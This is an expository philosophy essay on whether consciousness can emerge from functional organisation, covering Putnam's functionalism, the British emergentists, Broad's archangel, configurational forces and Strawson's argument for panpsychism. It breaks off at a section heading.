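# Brute Emergence and the Causal Power of Organisation

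## Organisation, realisers and emergence

Many accounts of consciousness hold that experience depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. On such an account, a brain has experiences because its parts interact in a certain pattern, and a machine made of different material would have them too if its parts interacted in the same pattern. Critics object that experience would then arise from an arrangement of parts that have no experience themselves, as a brute fact that nothing about the parts explains. They also object that an arrangement has no causal power beyond that of the physical system that has it, and so cannot produce experience or anything else.

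Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like for a subject to be in a state. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) describes a system as conscious in this sense when there is something it feels like from the system's own perspective. The hurt of a burn is an experience, while pulling the hand away and being able to report the burn are not, though both usually accompany the hurt.

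### An adder built twice

A simple machine, the one-bit adder, is enough to introduce most of the other terms. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives their sum as a two-digit binary number. The left digit is the carry and the right digit is the sum bit.

| First input | Second input | Carry | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

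The last row is the only one with a carry, since one and one make two, which in binary is 10.

Three units are enough to build it. The "both" unit switches on when both inputs are on, and its state is the carry. The "either" unit switches on when at least one input is on. The third unit switches on when "either" is on and "both" is off, and its state is the sum bit. Suppose an engineer builds the units from relays, which are switches opened or closed by an electromagnet pulling a metal arm. Later she builds the machine again, unit for unit, from transistors, small pieces of semiconductor in which a voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others.

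The two machines have the same truth table and the same organisation. A system's organisation is the pattern of causal relations among its parts, described without saying what the parts are made of. In each machine, the "both" unit holds the sum unit off, and the "either" unit turns the sum unit on when nothing holds it off. The machines differ in most other ways. The relay machine clicks, takes some thousandths of a second to settle, and deflects a nearby compass needle. The transistor machine is silent and much faster. Each machine is a realiser of the organisation, meaning a particular physical system that has it. Much of the argument about causal power depends on the fact that a realiser is the parts and their arrangement together, including the wiring.

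Systems with the same truth table can differ in organisation. A third device might store the four answers in four slots and look up the right one. It would match the adders in every row, but its parts would not interact as theirs do. How finely to describe a system is therefore a separate question. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels of functional description: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. They argue that theories of consciousness differ largely over which level is critical. Two people can therefore agree that organisation fixes experience but disagree about whether the lookup device shares the adders' organisation at the level that matters.

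Multiple realisability is the possibility that physically different realisers share one organisation. It is common outside the mind. Mousetraps and valve lifters are the stock examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* takes from the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor. Memory is probably multiply realisable but water is not, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*. The adder has features of both sorts. Its adding depends on its organisation and survives the change from relays to transistors, while the click and the pull on the compass depend on the material and do not survive. Defenders and critics of organisation disagree about which sort of feature experience is.

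### Putnam's proposal about pain

Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument for counting mental states among the cases where organisation adds something. He published it in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates" and reprinted it in 1975 as *The nature of mental states*. Putnam asked whether pain is a brain state in the way that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, which would be an empirical identification rather than a definition of the word "pain". He thought it more plausible that pain is a functional state of the whole organism.

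Putnam explained functional states using the probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine with a set of states, sensory inputs and motor outputs. A machine table lists, for every state and every set of inputs, the probability of each next state and each output. The table contains nothing else about the states, so it distinguishes them only by their place in this pattern. In Putnam's terms, a Description of a system is any true statement that the system has states related in this way, and the table is the system's Functional Organization relative to that Description.

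Block's *What is functionalism* describes a machine with two states. If the machine is in S1 and receives a 1, it goes into S2 and emits "Odd"; if it is in S2 and receives a 1, it goes back to S1 and emits "Even". Being in S1 is just being in some state P for which there is another state Q, where P and Q are related in this way to each other, to the input and to the two outputs. An engineer can make this machine out of the adder by storing the last sum bit, adding each new 1 to it and discarding the carry. The engineer can use relays or transistors, because S1 and S2 are defined without reference to either.

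Putnam's hypothesis about pain has four clauses:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind, which is what its capacity for pain consists in.
3. No such organism divides into parts that separately have Descriptions of that kind.
4. Each Description of that kind goes with a particular set of sensory inputs, and an organism that fits the Description is in pain exactly when it is receiving at least one input from that set.

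The third clause prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject of pain. Putnam conceded that the first clause is empty, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. This concession matters to the later dispute over what it takes to implement a computation. He left it to psychology to discover the right kind of organisation, but he expected it to include something like a ranking of preferences, some way of learning from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

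Putnam's case against the brain-state view rests on the variety of animals. If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in that state whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. Putnam allowed that this might turn out to be true, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are nearly alike, and pain might have evolved in the same way. But the brain-state view has to hold for every mental state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in the two animals. The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1969 that identities can be relative to a kind of creature, so that pain is one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. If he is right, such differences refute only the claim that each mental state is the same physical state in every species.

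The argument is strongest for states like thirst. Putnam observed that nobody would count an animal as thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed at drinking, and that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar physical detail. The same evidence is more indirect for how pain feels, because one must already assume that similar feelings go with similar functions. A functionalist need not make that assumption. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software*, points out that one may be a functionalist about all aspects of mental states or only about those that are not phenomenal.

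Putnam added that his hypothesis is compatible with dualism, since a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could be a probabilistic automaton. So the claim that a system has a certain functional organisation does not settle what the system consists of, or even whether it is wholly physical.

### Functionalism, computation and substrate

Three views that descend from this proposal often pass for one. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is: what brings it about, what it brings about, and how it combines with other states. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for mental states, experience included. Substrate independence is the claim that any material will do for experience, provided the organisation is right. ("Any material" must mean any that can take on the organisation. Nobody can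 wind a relay out of wet sand.)

Piccinini distinguishes functionalism from its computational version. Functionalism identifies the mind with the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything functionally equivalent to it. Computationalism adds that this organisation is computational, which a functionalist need not accept. As an example of confusing the two, Piccinini cites the philosopher Paul Churchland, who argued that functionalism is false because the brain does not compute in the manner of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of step-by-step computation. That conclusion would follow only if functionalists had to believe that the brain computes in this way.

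One can accept substrate independence without accepting computational functionalism. Suppose someone believes that experience requires parts that physically act on one another all at once, as neurons do. An ordinary computer can calculate how such a network would behave, but the parts of its processor and memory do not interact in that way, so this person will say that the computation is not enough. She can still allow that a network of silicon parts would have experience if those parts physically acted on one another in the required way.

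Integrated information theory, which ties experience to how far a system's parts causally constrain one another as a whole, comes close to that position. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) says the theory is generally thought incompatible with functionalism because it requires a physical causal structure that standard computer architectures lack. This is a requirement about structure, not chemistry. In the scheme of Chandaria and colleagues, functionalism belongs to the computational level and integrated information theory to the level of intrinsic causal structure. The same paper cites the biologist Michael Levin, who takes a much less physicalist route. He proposes that patterns exist in a non-physical "Platonic space" and that physical systems serve as interfaces to them. The material would then not matter, for reasons that have little to do with computation.

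Conversely, computational functionalism may be true even if substrate independence is false. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that if computational functionalism is true, and some conscious animal cannot be programmed, then the computation that experience requires cannot be a program. If it were, the animal would have to be able to carry out the program's basic instructions, and it cannot. Kleiner concludes that experience would have to be a "mortal" computation, computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. The proof assumes that whatever performs a program's computation can also perform that program's basic instructions. The wired adder casts doubt on this assumption, because it cannot run a program, yet many people would say that it performs the same computation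 as a program that adds.

### Powers and emergence

A causal power is what a thing or property can bring about in given circumstances. A relay coil has the power to pull its arm when current flows. If the engineer connects a lamp to the carry output, the "both" unit has the power to light it.

Causal closure is the principle that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The lighting of the lamp is a physical effect, and the currents in the wires are sufficient for it. Closure alone does not rule out a second cause alongside the physical one. Ruling it out requires a further premise against such double causation, which Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument supplies.

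Emergence concerns how the features of a whole relate to its parts. In weak emergence, a whole has features that its parts lack, but these follow from the parts, their arrangement and the basic laws of nature. For example, a circuit of relays can add although no single relay can, and anyone who knows how relays work and how these are wired can derive the circuit's truth table.

In strong emergence, a whole has features or powers that cannot be deduced, even in principle, from complete knowledge of its parts, their arrangement and the basic laws.

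Usage of "weakly emergent" varies. Chalmers reserves the term for what is unexpected given the low-level principles, such as the moving shapes that form in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. The adder would hardly qualify, since its sum bit is the output of an XOR gate, and Chalmers remarks that the properties of XOR follow obviously from those of its parts. But surprise depends on the observer, and neither objection to organisation relies on it. The relevant distinction here is between what can and cannot be deduced from the low-level facts. This distinction also matters for physicalism, the thesis that the physical facts wholly constitute and determine everything else. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Jessica Wilson (2024) counts weak emergence as compatible with physicalism and strong emergence as incompatible with it.

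Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without any experience seems logically coherent. He still thinks that, in our world, duplicating someone's brain state would duplicate their conscious state. He attributes this connection to a psychophysical law, a basic law of nature that links physical or organisational states to experiences and that no one can derive from physics.

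### Two charges

The explanatory charge is that nothing about an arrangement explains experience. A critic can grant every fact about which part acts on which, and how strongly, and still ask why experience accompanies any of this. The adder leaves no such question, because the wiring shows why the sum bit is off when both inputs are on.

The causal objection is that organisation adds no power to its realiser. When the carry lamp lights, the currents light it. It may be true and useful to say that the lamp lit because the machine added one and one, but if the objection is right, the addition has no further influence on the lamp. Alexander Lerchner goes further in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), questioning whether the organisation that computer science describes belongs to the machine at all. Lerchner argues that symbolic computation is a description that depends on a conscious agent sorting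 continuous physical events into meaningful states, rather than an intrinsic physical process.

Answering the explanatory charge need not answer the causal one, as the adder shows. Its adding is completely explained, but whether adding causes anything that the currents do not remains open. Similarly, if somebody derived the pain of a burn from the organisation of a nervous system, the pain would no longer be brute, but a critic could still hold that the neurons do all the causing.

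Answering the causal charge also does not settle the explanatory one. If a law made matter wired as an adder move in ways that the laws for its separate parts do not predict, organisation would have a power of its own. This would violate causal closure if the new influence were not itself physical, and it would still give no reason to expect the adder to feel anything. Chalmers calls such a case emergent behaviour without emergent qualities, and he sees nothing incoherent in it. In the reverse case, emergent qualities without emergent behaviour, experience would be epiphenomenal, meaning that it has causes but no effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* observes that this option is consistent with causal closure, although strong emergence in its usual form is not. Epiphenomenalism has the awkward consequence that people's experiences would not cause their beliefs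 about those experiences.

Opponents of computational functionalism also have to ask separately what grounds consciousness and whether it has causal power. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects computationalism and grounds consciousness in the metabolic organisation of living things. It then asks whether consciousness, on this account, has any causal power or is epiphenomenal. To keep open the possibility of causal power, the paper turns to Tom Froese's separate proposal that consciousness acts when the physical situation leaves the future undetermined.

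Putnam's identification of pain with a functional state is a reply to the explanatory charge. He argued that if pain is a functional state, nobody can sensibly ask what makes pain accompany that state, just as nobody can sensibly ask what makes light accompany electromagnetic radiation if light is that radiation. The reply works only if the identification is true of the feeling of pain as well as the behaviour. The causal charge remains even if pain is a functional state, because functional states may have no powers beyond those of their realisers.

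## What makes emergence brute

Emergence is brute when nothing about the base explains why the new feature arises or why it is the way it is. The base consists of the parts, their arrangement and the basic laws. These laws must also govern the same parts in other arrangements. Without this restriction, someone could propose a basic law that any matter wired as an adder feels a faint itch. The itch would then follow from the wiring and the law, but the law would only restate what needed explaining.

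Brute facts are not objectionable in themselves. Symons (2018), in *Brute Facts about Emergence*, frames the dispute in terms of the Principle of Sufficient Reason, which holds that everything has an explanation. Few metaphysicians now accept the principle in its strongest form, partly because Peter van Inwagen argued that it would make every truth necessary. Most people can accept that the charge of the electron has no explanation. Brute emergence is harder to accept because the unexplained fact concerns one complicated arrangement of matter, and one would expect the parts and their laws to determine everything about it.

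### Surprise, difficulty and vocabulary

Emergence can be surprising without being brute. A cellular automaton's rules produce every moving shape that appears in it, even if the shapes surprise the person running it.

Practical unpredictability can look more like bruteness. Mark Bedau defines a state as weakly emergent when one can derive it from a system's small-scale dynamics and outside conditions only by simulation. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes explain in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem* that this means reproducing every intermediate step. Symons gives the example of a particle drifting in a fluid. An astronomer can find Jupiter's future position with a single calculation, but nobody has a general formula that does the same for the particle, so a computer has to approximate the flow step by step.

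Symons calls the lack of a shortcut a "scientifically respectable brute fact". That may be right, but the brute fact is then only that the explanation cannot be shortened. Each step still follows from the one before, and anyone who went through them all would see why the particle ended up where it did. Brute emergence, as defined above, would leave something unexplained even after the last step.

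Irreducible vocabulary is a matter of language. Water and mercury are both liquids, although water consists of molecules and mercury of metal atoms that hold together quite differently, and no phrase in particle physics means "liquid". A physicist can still work out from the particles in each case that the substance will pour. Deduction can fail for many reasons that do not imply strong emergence. According to *Emergence's Collapse Problem*, Wilson does not treat even an in-principle failure of deduction as distinctive of strong emergence.

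Lacking an explanation does not prove that none exists, and Symons points out that such proofs are rare. His example is the physicist John Bell's theorem, which shows that no explanation restricted to local interactions can account for the behaviour of entangled particles. There is no such theorem about life or consciousness, so anyone who calls experience brute has to argue for it in some other way.

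### How molecules make a liquid

Liquidity is the usual example of a new feature that is not brute. A liquid keeps its volume but takes the shape of its container, and no single molecule of water is liquid. Yet the liquidity of water follows from how its molecules interact and move. They attract one another at short range but repel one another strongly if pushed closer, and they move constantly, faster as the temperature rises.

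In ice, the molecules move too weakly to leave their neighbours, so each stays in place and the whole is rigid. In steam, they move violently enough to escape one another altogether. In liquid water, a molecule has enough energy to slip past its neighbours but seldom enough to leave them all. The molecules therefore stay packed together, which is why the water keeps its volume and resists squeezing. But they keep changing neighbours, so nothing holds the water's shape against a steady sideways push. When someone tips a jug, gravity supplies such a push, and the water flows until something stops it.

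Someone who accepted all of this and still asked why the water was liquid would not have understood the word "liquid". To be liquid is to stay together while flowing, and given how the molecules behave, the water must do this. The same account explains why syrup gets thicker in the cold. Calculating the exact freezing point of water from the properties of its molecules is very hard, but this is another case of practical unpredictability.

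The derivation succeeds because liquidity is a kind of behaviour, and the behaviour of the whole is made up of the movements of its parts. The derivation does not extend to how water feels to someone touching it.

### Mill and Alexander on new qualities

Liquid water was once among the favourite examples of the British emergentists, according to Hilbert and Sartenaer's *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. This loose group of writers, active from the 1840s to the 1920s, held that new qualities appear when matter reaches certain kinds of complexity, and that these qualities depend on the matter but could not be deduced from it.

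John Stuart Mill supplied the starting point in *A System of Logic* (1843), where he distinguished two ways in which causes combine, in the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*. If one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. Mill thought this fails in chemistry, because two substances combine into a third whose properties are not the sum of theirs. He called the laws that govern such cases heteropathic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill held that these laws add to the mechanical laws without replacing them, so the atoms in a compound still have weight and obey the laws of motion. George Henry Lewes called Mill's second kind of effect "emergent" in 1875.

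Samuel Alexander made the lack of explanation part of the doctrine. In *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), he held that physical and chemical processes of a certain complexity have the quality of life, and that the investigator must accept this with "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth, because it cannot be explained. Symons reads Alexander as a reluctant emergentist, who professed a horror of ultimate and undefinable notions and accepted them only because he thought the special sciences had found different kinds of thing in nature. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a third member of the group, advised his readers to "bow the head" before emergent qualities.

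Both men recommended natural piety as an attitude for people who already had a reason to believe in emergence, not as a reason in itself. The reason was always an example, usually from chemistry. If science later explained the example, the piety would have been premature.

### Broad's archangel

C. D. Broad gave the doctrine its most exact form in 1925. A clock, wrote Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, behaves in a way peculiar to clocks, but a person who had never seen one could predict what it would do from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. Broad called an explanation of this sort mechanistic. In an emergent case, by contrast, parts A, B and C stand in a relation R, and three things hold:

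1. Every whole made of such parts in such a relation has a certain property.
2. The parts can also occur in wholes where the relation is different.
3. Nobody could deduce the property, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in those other wholes.

The property always comes with the arrangement, but we can learn about it only by studying the property itself. The adder is not emergent in this sense, because its truth table follows from its units and their wiring.

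Broad saw that even a mechanistic deduction needs more than facts about the parts. Suppose each of two taps, running alone, fills a tank at a certain rate. It does not follow logically that together they fill it at the sum of those rates, and if both draw on the same pipe they may fill it more slowly. The deduction also needs a law of composition, which states how separate behaviours combine and can be learned only from experience. Hilbert and Sartenaer report that critics later used this point against Broad. People learn the laws of motion from experience just as they learn the laws of chemistry, so the critics asked why only the chemical laws should be called emergent.

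Broad answered that the laws differ in generality. Vector addition, once tested on some systems, applies to clocks nobody has built yet. But the law linking the properties of silver chloride to those of silver and chlorine was, as far as Broad knew, "unique and ultimate". It was not a special case of any wider law, and a chemist could discover it only by studying silver chloride.

Broad called laws of this sort trans-ordinal, because they connect things of one order, such as chemical compounds, with things of the next order up, such as living bodies. If reproduction is emergent, a trans-ordinal law states that bodies with a certain chemical make-up and structure can reproduce. Not every distinctive feature of living bodies would need such a law. Much about the beating of the heart, for example, might follow from ordinary chemistry and mechanics. Broad saw nothing unscientific in trans-ordinal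 laws, since once discovered they support predictions and experiments like any other laws.

To separate emergence from mere difficulty, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and can see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, the archangel cannot predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. If chemistry is mechanistic, he can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia, in what proportions, and that the gas dissolves readily in water. Even then, he can predict the changes the gas causes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but not that a smell will accompany them, or that it will be the smell of ammonia.

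If Broad is right, the smell is therefore brute in both of the ways the definition mentions. Nothing in the microstructure explains why there is a smell at all or why it is this one. Broad concluded that trans-physical laws, which link microscopic events to qualities such as colours and smells, are emergent whether or not the laws of chemistry are. In support, he argued that anyone can describe a motion nobody has ever seen by stating its direction and speed, but nobody could form the concept of sky-blue without having seen something blue. A physicalist can reply that the archangel's lack of a concept shows nothing about nature, since he might be unable to deduce that a certain nervous process is a smell even if it is one.

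### Forces that need an arrangement

Brian McLaughlin's paper "The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism" (1992) interprets British emergentism as a belief in configurational forces, which are fundamental forces that only complex configurations of particles can exert. Particles would not exert such a force singly or in simple groups, but would begin to exert it when they formed, say, a living cell. The gravity of a galaxy is not a configurational force, because it is the combined pull of all the matter in the galaxy, and each piece of that matter would also pull if it were alone. McLaughlin's *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) repeats that the idea is coherent, that whether such forces exist is an empirical question, and that there seems to be no evidence for any.

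To get evidence of brute emergence, an experimenter would have to measure how some particles interact in simple settings, calculate how they should move in the special arrangement, and find that they moved differently. The discrepancy would have to appear when the particles were in that arrangement and disappear when they were not. She would also need to rule out mistakes in the calculation, outside influences, and an undiscovered force of the ordinary kind, which acts between particles however they are arranged. If all this succeeded, the basic equations for a particle would be different inside a brain than inside a block of ice.

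Chemical bonding seemed a likely place to find such a force. Broad wrote in 1925 that nothing known about oxygen by itself gave any reason to expect it to combine with hydrogen. Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, and Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied it to the hydrogen molecule in 1927. The molecule has two protons and two electrons. Their energy comes from their motion and from the electrical forces between the six pairs of particles, of which four attract and two repel. The same electrical forces act within and between separate atoms. Without adding a chemical force, Heitler and London found that the total energy is lower when the atoms are close together than when they are far apart, so the atoms bind.

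Schrödinger's equation does not itself exclude configurational forces, as McLaughlin acknowledges. A physicist could add a term that is zero except in some special arrangement. The case against such forces is that calculations without the added term have agreed with measurement.

McLaughlin also takes an argument from the physicist Sean Carroll. In quantum field theory, the current theory of particles and forces, what happens to a field at one point depends directly only on the other fields at that point. A configurational force would involve a whole region at once, so discovering one would refute the theory, whereas discovering a new particle or an ordinary new force would not. The theory does not cover the neighbourhood of black holes or the very early universe, but brains fall well within its scope.

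Chemistry still offers emergentists some support. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure*, describes a long-standing problem: isomers, which are compounds with the same atoms in different structures, have identical Hamiltonians, the expressions for total energy in Schrödinger's equation. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are such a pair, yet only ethanol intoxicates people. Hendry infers that chemical properties do not reduce to quantum mechanics. The problem is serious for anyone who hopes to derive molecular structure from the equation alone. But it gives no evidence of a configurational force, and a defender of mechanism may treat the structure as part of the arrangement, which the definition of brute emergence allows one to take as given. That defence assumes that quantum mechanics allows definite structures, which is part of the dispute.

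McLaughlin says that quantum mechanics brought down the emergentist movement and that the emergentists had made no philosophical mistake. Hilbert and Sartenaer disagree. They point to emergentist books published well after 1925 and to a series of philosophical attacks, such as Stephen Pepper's 1926 argument that emergent qualities must either depend so heavily on matter that materialism is true or be so independent of it that dualism is true. They also note that logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science, regarded natural piety as bad metaphysics. But they do not contest McLaughlin's claim that the doctrine of configurational forces is false, so the evidence against the forces holds whichever account of the movement's decline is right.

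That evidence concerns how matter moves. If no configurational forces exist, the archangel can predict every movement in the nose and brain of someone sniffing ammonia, but this doesn't help him predict the smell. Conversely, McLaughlin argues that even if complex arrangements of neurons exerted a force of their own, that force might be just another physical force, and acts of will might still have no effects.

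### Laws, kinds and collective powers

Chalmers takes strong emergence from the British emergentists, but he drops the reference to forces and requires only that the emergent phenomenon can't be deduced from lower-level facts. The smell of ammonia can therefore count as strongly emergent even if every particle moves exactly as physics predicts. In a 2006 passage that Symons quotes, Chalmers added that we would have to expand our conception of nature to accommodate anything strongly emergent relative to physics.

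The expansion he has in mind is a set of psychophysical laws. On this view, each particular smell has an explanation, since it follows from the state of the brain and a law, but the law itself is now the brute fact. How much of an improvement this is depends on how many laws there are. Broad thought there must be at least as many as there are irreducible kinds of sensory quality, which would leave many facts unexplained. A few simple laws that covered every experience would be more like the law of gravitation, where explanation also has to end somewhere.

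Robert Van Gulick (2001) classifies emergent features by how far they depart from the features of the parts. A statue has a mass that none of its molecules has, but the molecules have masses too, so only the specific value is new. Liquidity differs in kind from any feature of a molecule, which he calls modest kind emergence. In radical kind emergence, the feature also differs in kind, and neither its existence nor its nature is necessitated by the features of the parts, the way they combine and the laws that govern them.

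Here bruteness is part of the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weak emergence typically involves metaphysical necessity, which holds without exception or condition, while strong emergence involves only nomological necessity, which holds given the actual laws of nature. There could not be a world with the same water molecules in the same arrangement under the same molecular laws but no liquid. If pain is radically emergent, though, there could be a world with the same brains and the same physics but no pain, and only an additional law prevents ours from being like that.

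Other accounts try to make emergence intelligible by giving the parts a power they can exercise only together. In *Explaining the Ontological Emergence of Consciousness*, Woodward compares lifting a car with forming a club. Several people can lift a car because each can lift part of its weight, but they can form a club even though nobody has the power to form part of one alone. Woodward proposes that the ultimate constituents of matter have a collective power of this second kind, which is the power to produce experience jointly. This is not panpsychism, because the constituents have no experience themselves.

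Woodward sees that the comparison leaves a lot to explain. People form a club by talking to one another and sharing an intention, which particles cannot do. He tentatively suggests that quantum entanglement lets particles in the brain act as one. He must also explain why the particles in a brain exercise the power and those in a toilet cistern do not. If feedback loops were enough, the cistern would be conscious too. If the power required a cortex and a thalamus, the condition would be strangely specific for something fundamental.

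Drawing on the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, Woodward proposes that the system must work like a central nervous system and contain subsystems whose demands on behaviour can clash. Someone carrying a hot plate to the table, for example, has an urge to drop it and an urge to get it there. Woodward does not know how many clashing subsystems the power requires, though he says two or three would be a tidier answer than fourteen.

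Woodward treats the threshold as contingent, so in another world experience might have required much more complexity or much less. He also holds that a causal power's nature consists entirely of its effect and the conditions under which it produces that effect. On that view, saying that particles have a collective power to produce experience just means that particles in certain arrangements produce experience, which is what needed explaining. The brute fact remains, but it is now a fact about the powers of the particles. This may still be progress, because any theory has to leave some fundamental powers unexplained, and a single power with simple conditions would be easier to accept than a separate brute fact for every kind of brain.

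One can say that silver and chlorine have latent properties that show only when they combine, or that a new law applies to the compound. Broad noticed that these descriptions are hard to tell apart, and he thought the choice between them made little practical difference. This creates what is often called the collapse problem for emergentists. If the description of the parts includes all such latent properties, then every feature of a whole follows from its parts, and nothing is emergent.

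### A test for bruteness

The restriction on laws at the beginning of this section also deals with latent powers. The base may include only those laws and powers that also show themselves when the parts are arranged in other ways. With that in place, a reader can put two questions to any claim that a feature emerges:

1. Given the parts, the arrangement and the basic laws, must the feature be there?
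2. Does anything in the base explain why?

Both answers are yes for liquidity and no for the smell of ammonia as Broad and Chalmers understand it. Woodward's collective power changes the first answer to yes only if the base includes that power. The restriction excludes the power because it has no other effect by which anyone could detect it.

Someone might hold that a certain brain state necessitates pain, in the strongest sense, yet be unable to explain why. McLaughlin raises a related difficulty for Wilson's account of weak emergence, on which a feature has only powers that its physical base already has. Such a feature might still depend on a fundamental law linking it to the base, so the absence of new powers does not guarantee an explanation. McLaughlin therefore requires the linking law to hold in virtue of physical laws and conditions, and asks for an account of how it does.

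Functionalists can explain why a physical state brings a functional state with it, since any physical state that plays the right causal role does so by playing that role. A physicalist who does not identify the feeling of pain with a functional or physical state needs some other explanation of why the brain state must bring the feeling. If there is none, the connection between the brain state and the feeling is brute, even if it is necessary.

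## Strawson's case against emergent experience

In *Realistic Monism*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (2006) argues that it is incoherent to say that the feeling of pain emerges from a brain state as a brute fact, with nothing in the brain state to explain it. He claims that a feature emerges from a base only if something in the base accounts for it. Since experience exists and comes with brains, he concludes that the matter in brains must have experience in its basic nature.

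The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed the paper with seventeen commentaries and an almost hundred-page reply by Strawson. Most commentators rejected his conclusion, but they disagreed about where the argument goes wrong.

### Five premises

Strawson addresses physicalists who accept that experience is real. He uses the word "ultimates" for the fundamental constituents of the world, whether these turn out to be particles, fields or strings. His argument has five premises:

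1. Experience is real.
2. Everything concrete is physical, and everything physical consists of ultimates.
3. Whatever emerges from a base depends wholly on that base.
4. Where one thing depends wholly on another, it does so in virtue of something in the other's nature.
5. Nothing in the nature of a wholly non-experiential base could play this part for experience.

Concrete things are those that exist in space and time, unlike numbers. Experiences are concrete, so they are physical and consist of ultimates. If no ultimate has experience, experience must emerge when ultimates come together in the right way. It must then depend wholly on them in virtue of something about them, but by the last premise there is no such thing. So at least some ultimates have experience.

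Strawson calls this conclusion micropsychism. He moves from there to panpsychism because he thinks it unlikely that some of the world's ultimate constituents have experience and others don't. He suggests that this would be as odd as only some of them being in space and time.

The argument applies equally to neurons and relays. Strawson agrees with Thomas Nagel that someone could in principle make a normal human being, experiences included, out of a piano, by arranging enough of its electrons, protons and neutrons as they are in a living body. He denies only that this arrangement would be enough if the particles had no experience to begin with.

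### A demand on the base

Strawson regards total dependence as part of what "emerge" means. If some aspect of an experience did not come from the brain, it would have to come from somewhere else, and to that extent the experience would not have emerged from the brain. He adds that something in the base must ground this dependence, so he dismisses van Gulick's radical kind emergence as mystical.

A physicalist may object that every explanation ends in facts that people simply accept. Strawson agrees, but says this has no bearing on his argument. In a 1994 book he required the dependence of experience on its base to be intelligible, but by 2006 he thought the word "intelligible" was misleading because it suggests a requirement about what people can grasp. He means that something in the nature of the base must make the emerging feature what it is, even if no human could ever find it. In his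 terms, the dependence must be intelligible to God.

This protects the demand from one objection but makes it harder to show that matter fails to meet the demand. Everyone's bafflement would settle the question if the demand concerned human understanding, but it concerns what matter is like, so bafflement is at best evidence that matter fails to meet it.

Strawson tries to show that giving up the demand leads to absurdity. He argues that brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened, because nothing in the base would account for it. But emergentists also believe that the same base always brings the same experience, so the miracle would be regular. A miracle is by definition a violation of a law of nature, so a lawlike miracle is a contradiction. An emergentist can avoid the contradiction by positing a psychophysical law, as Chalmers does, because emergence would then obey a law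 of nature.

He also warns that if emergence can be brute, nothing is ruled out. Concrete things could emerge from abstract ones, and perhaps adding positive numbers could produce a negative one. The arithmetical comparison is poor because we can prove that positive numbers never have a negative sum, and nobody has a similar proof about matter and experience. Accepting one unexplained regularity because there is plenty of evidence for it also does not commit anyone to accepting others without evidence. Strawson himself is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that ultimates have their fundamental properties for no reason.

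### Nothing gives what it does not have

Strawson's argument draws on an old principle that nothing can give what it does not have. He cites a related Latin maxim, *ex nihilo nihil fit*, or "nothing comes from nothing". In *Emergent Panpsychism*, Godehard Bruentrup calls reasoning from the old principle the genetic argument, and says that it guides panpsychists generally.

The principle is false without some restriction. Strawson's own example is a cricket team, which can be made from eleven things that are not cricket teams. Bruentrup therefore requires only that what emerges was already present in some diminished form. Particles are not solid in the way a table is, but they have physical properties that can give rise to the table's solidity. He then distinguishes emergence within one of four basic attributes (concrete, abstract, physical and mental) from emergence between them. Complex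 physical objects can emerge from simple ones, but a stone could never emerge in a world that contained only abstract objects. He argues that, in the same way, a mind could never emerge in a world without any trace of experience.

The restricted principle is only as sound as its list of attributes. Around 1900 a vitalist, who thought that living things need something more than chemistry, might have put "living" on the list and concluded that life cannot emerge from lifeless matter. We can leave it off because biologists can now explain reproduction and growth in chemical terms. To know that "mental" belongs on the list, we would already have to know that no such explanation of experience is possible. The principle therefore assumes Strawson's last premise and gives no separate support for it.

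Strawson answers the comparison with life by asking the reader to imagine a machine that duplicates a child atom by atom. Physics, chemistry and biology can explain the duplicate's bodily functions in great detail, but they cannot explain its experience at all. He adds that the problems of life and experience have different histories. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, many people were happy to regard animals as physical machines except insofar as they had experience, while the problem of experience seemed as hard as it does now. This difference is a good reason to doubt that the problem of experience will be solved as the problem of life was, but it is still a fact about which explanations people have found.

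### Liquidity and the family of physical concepts

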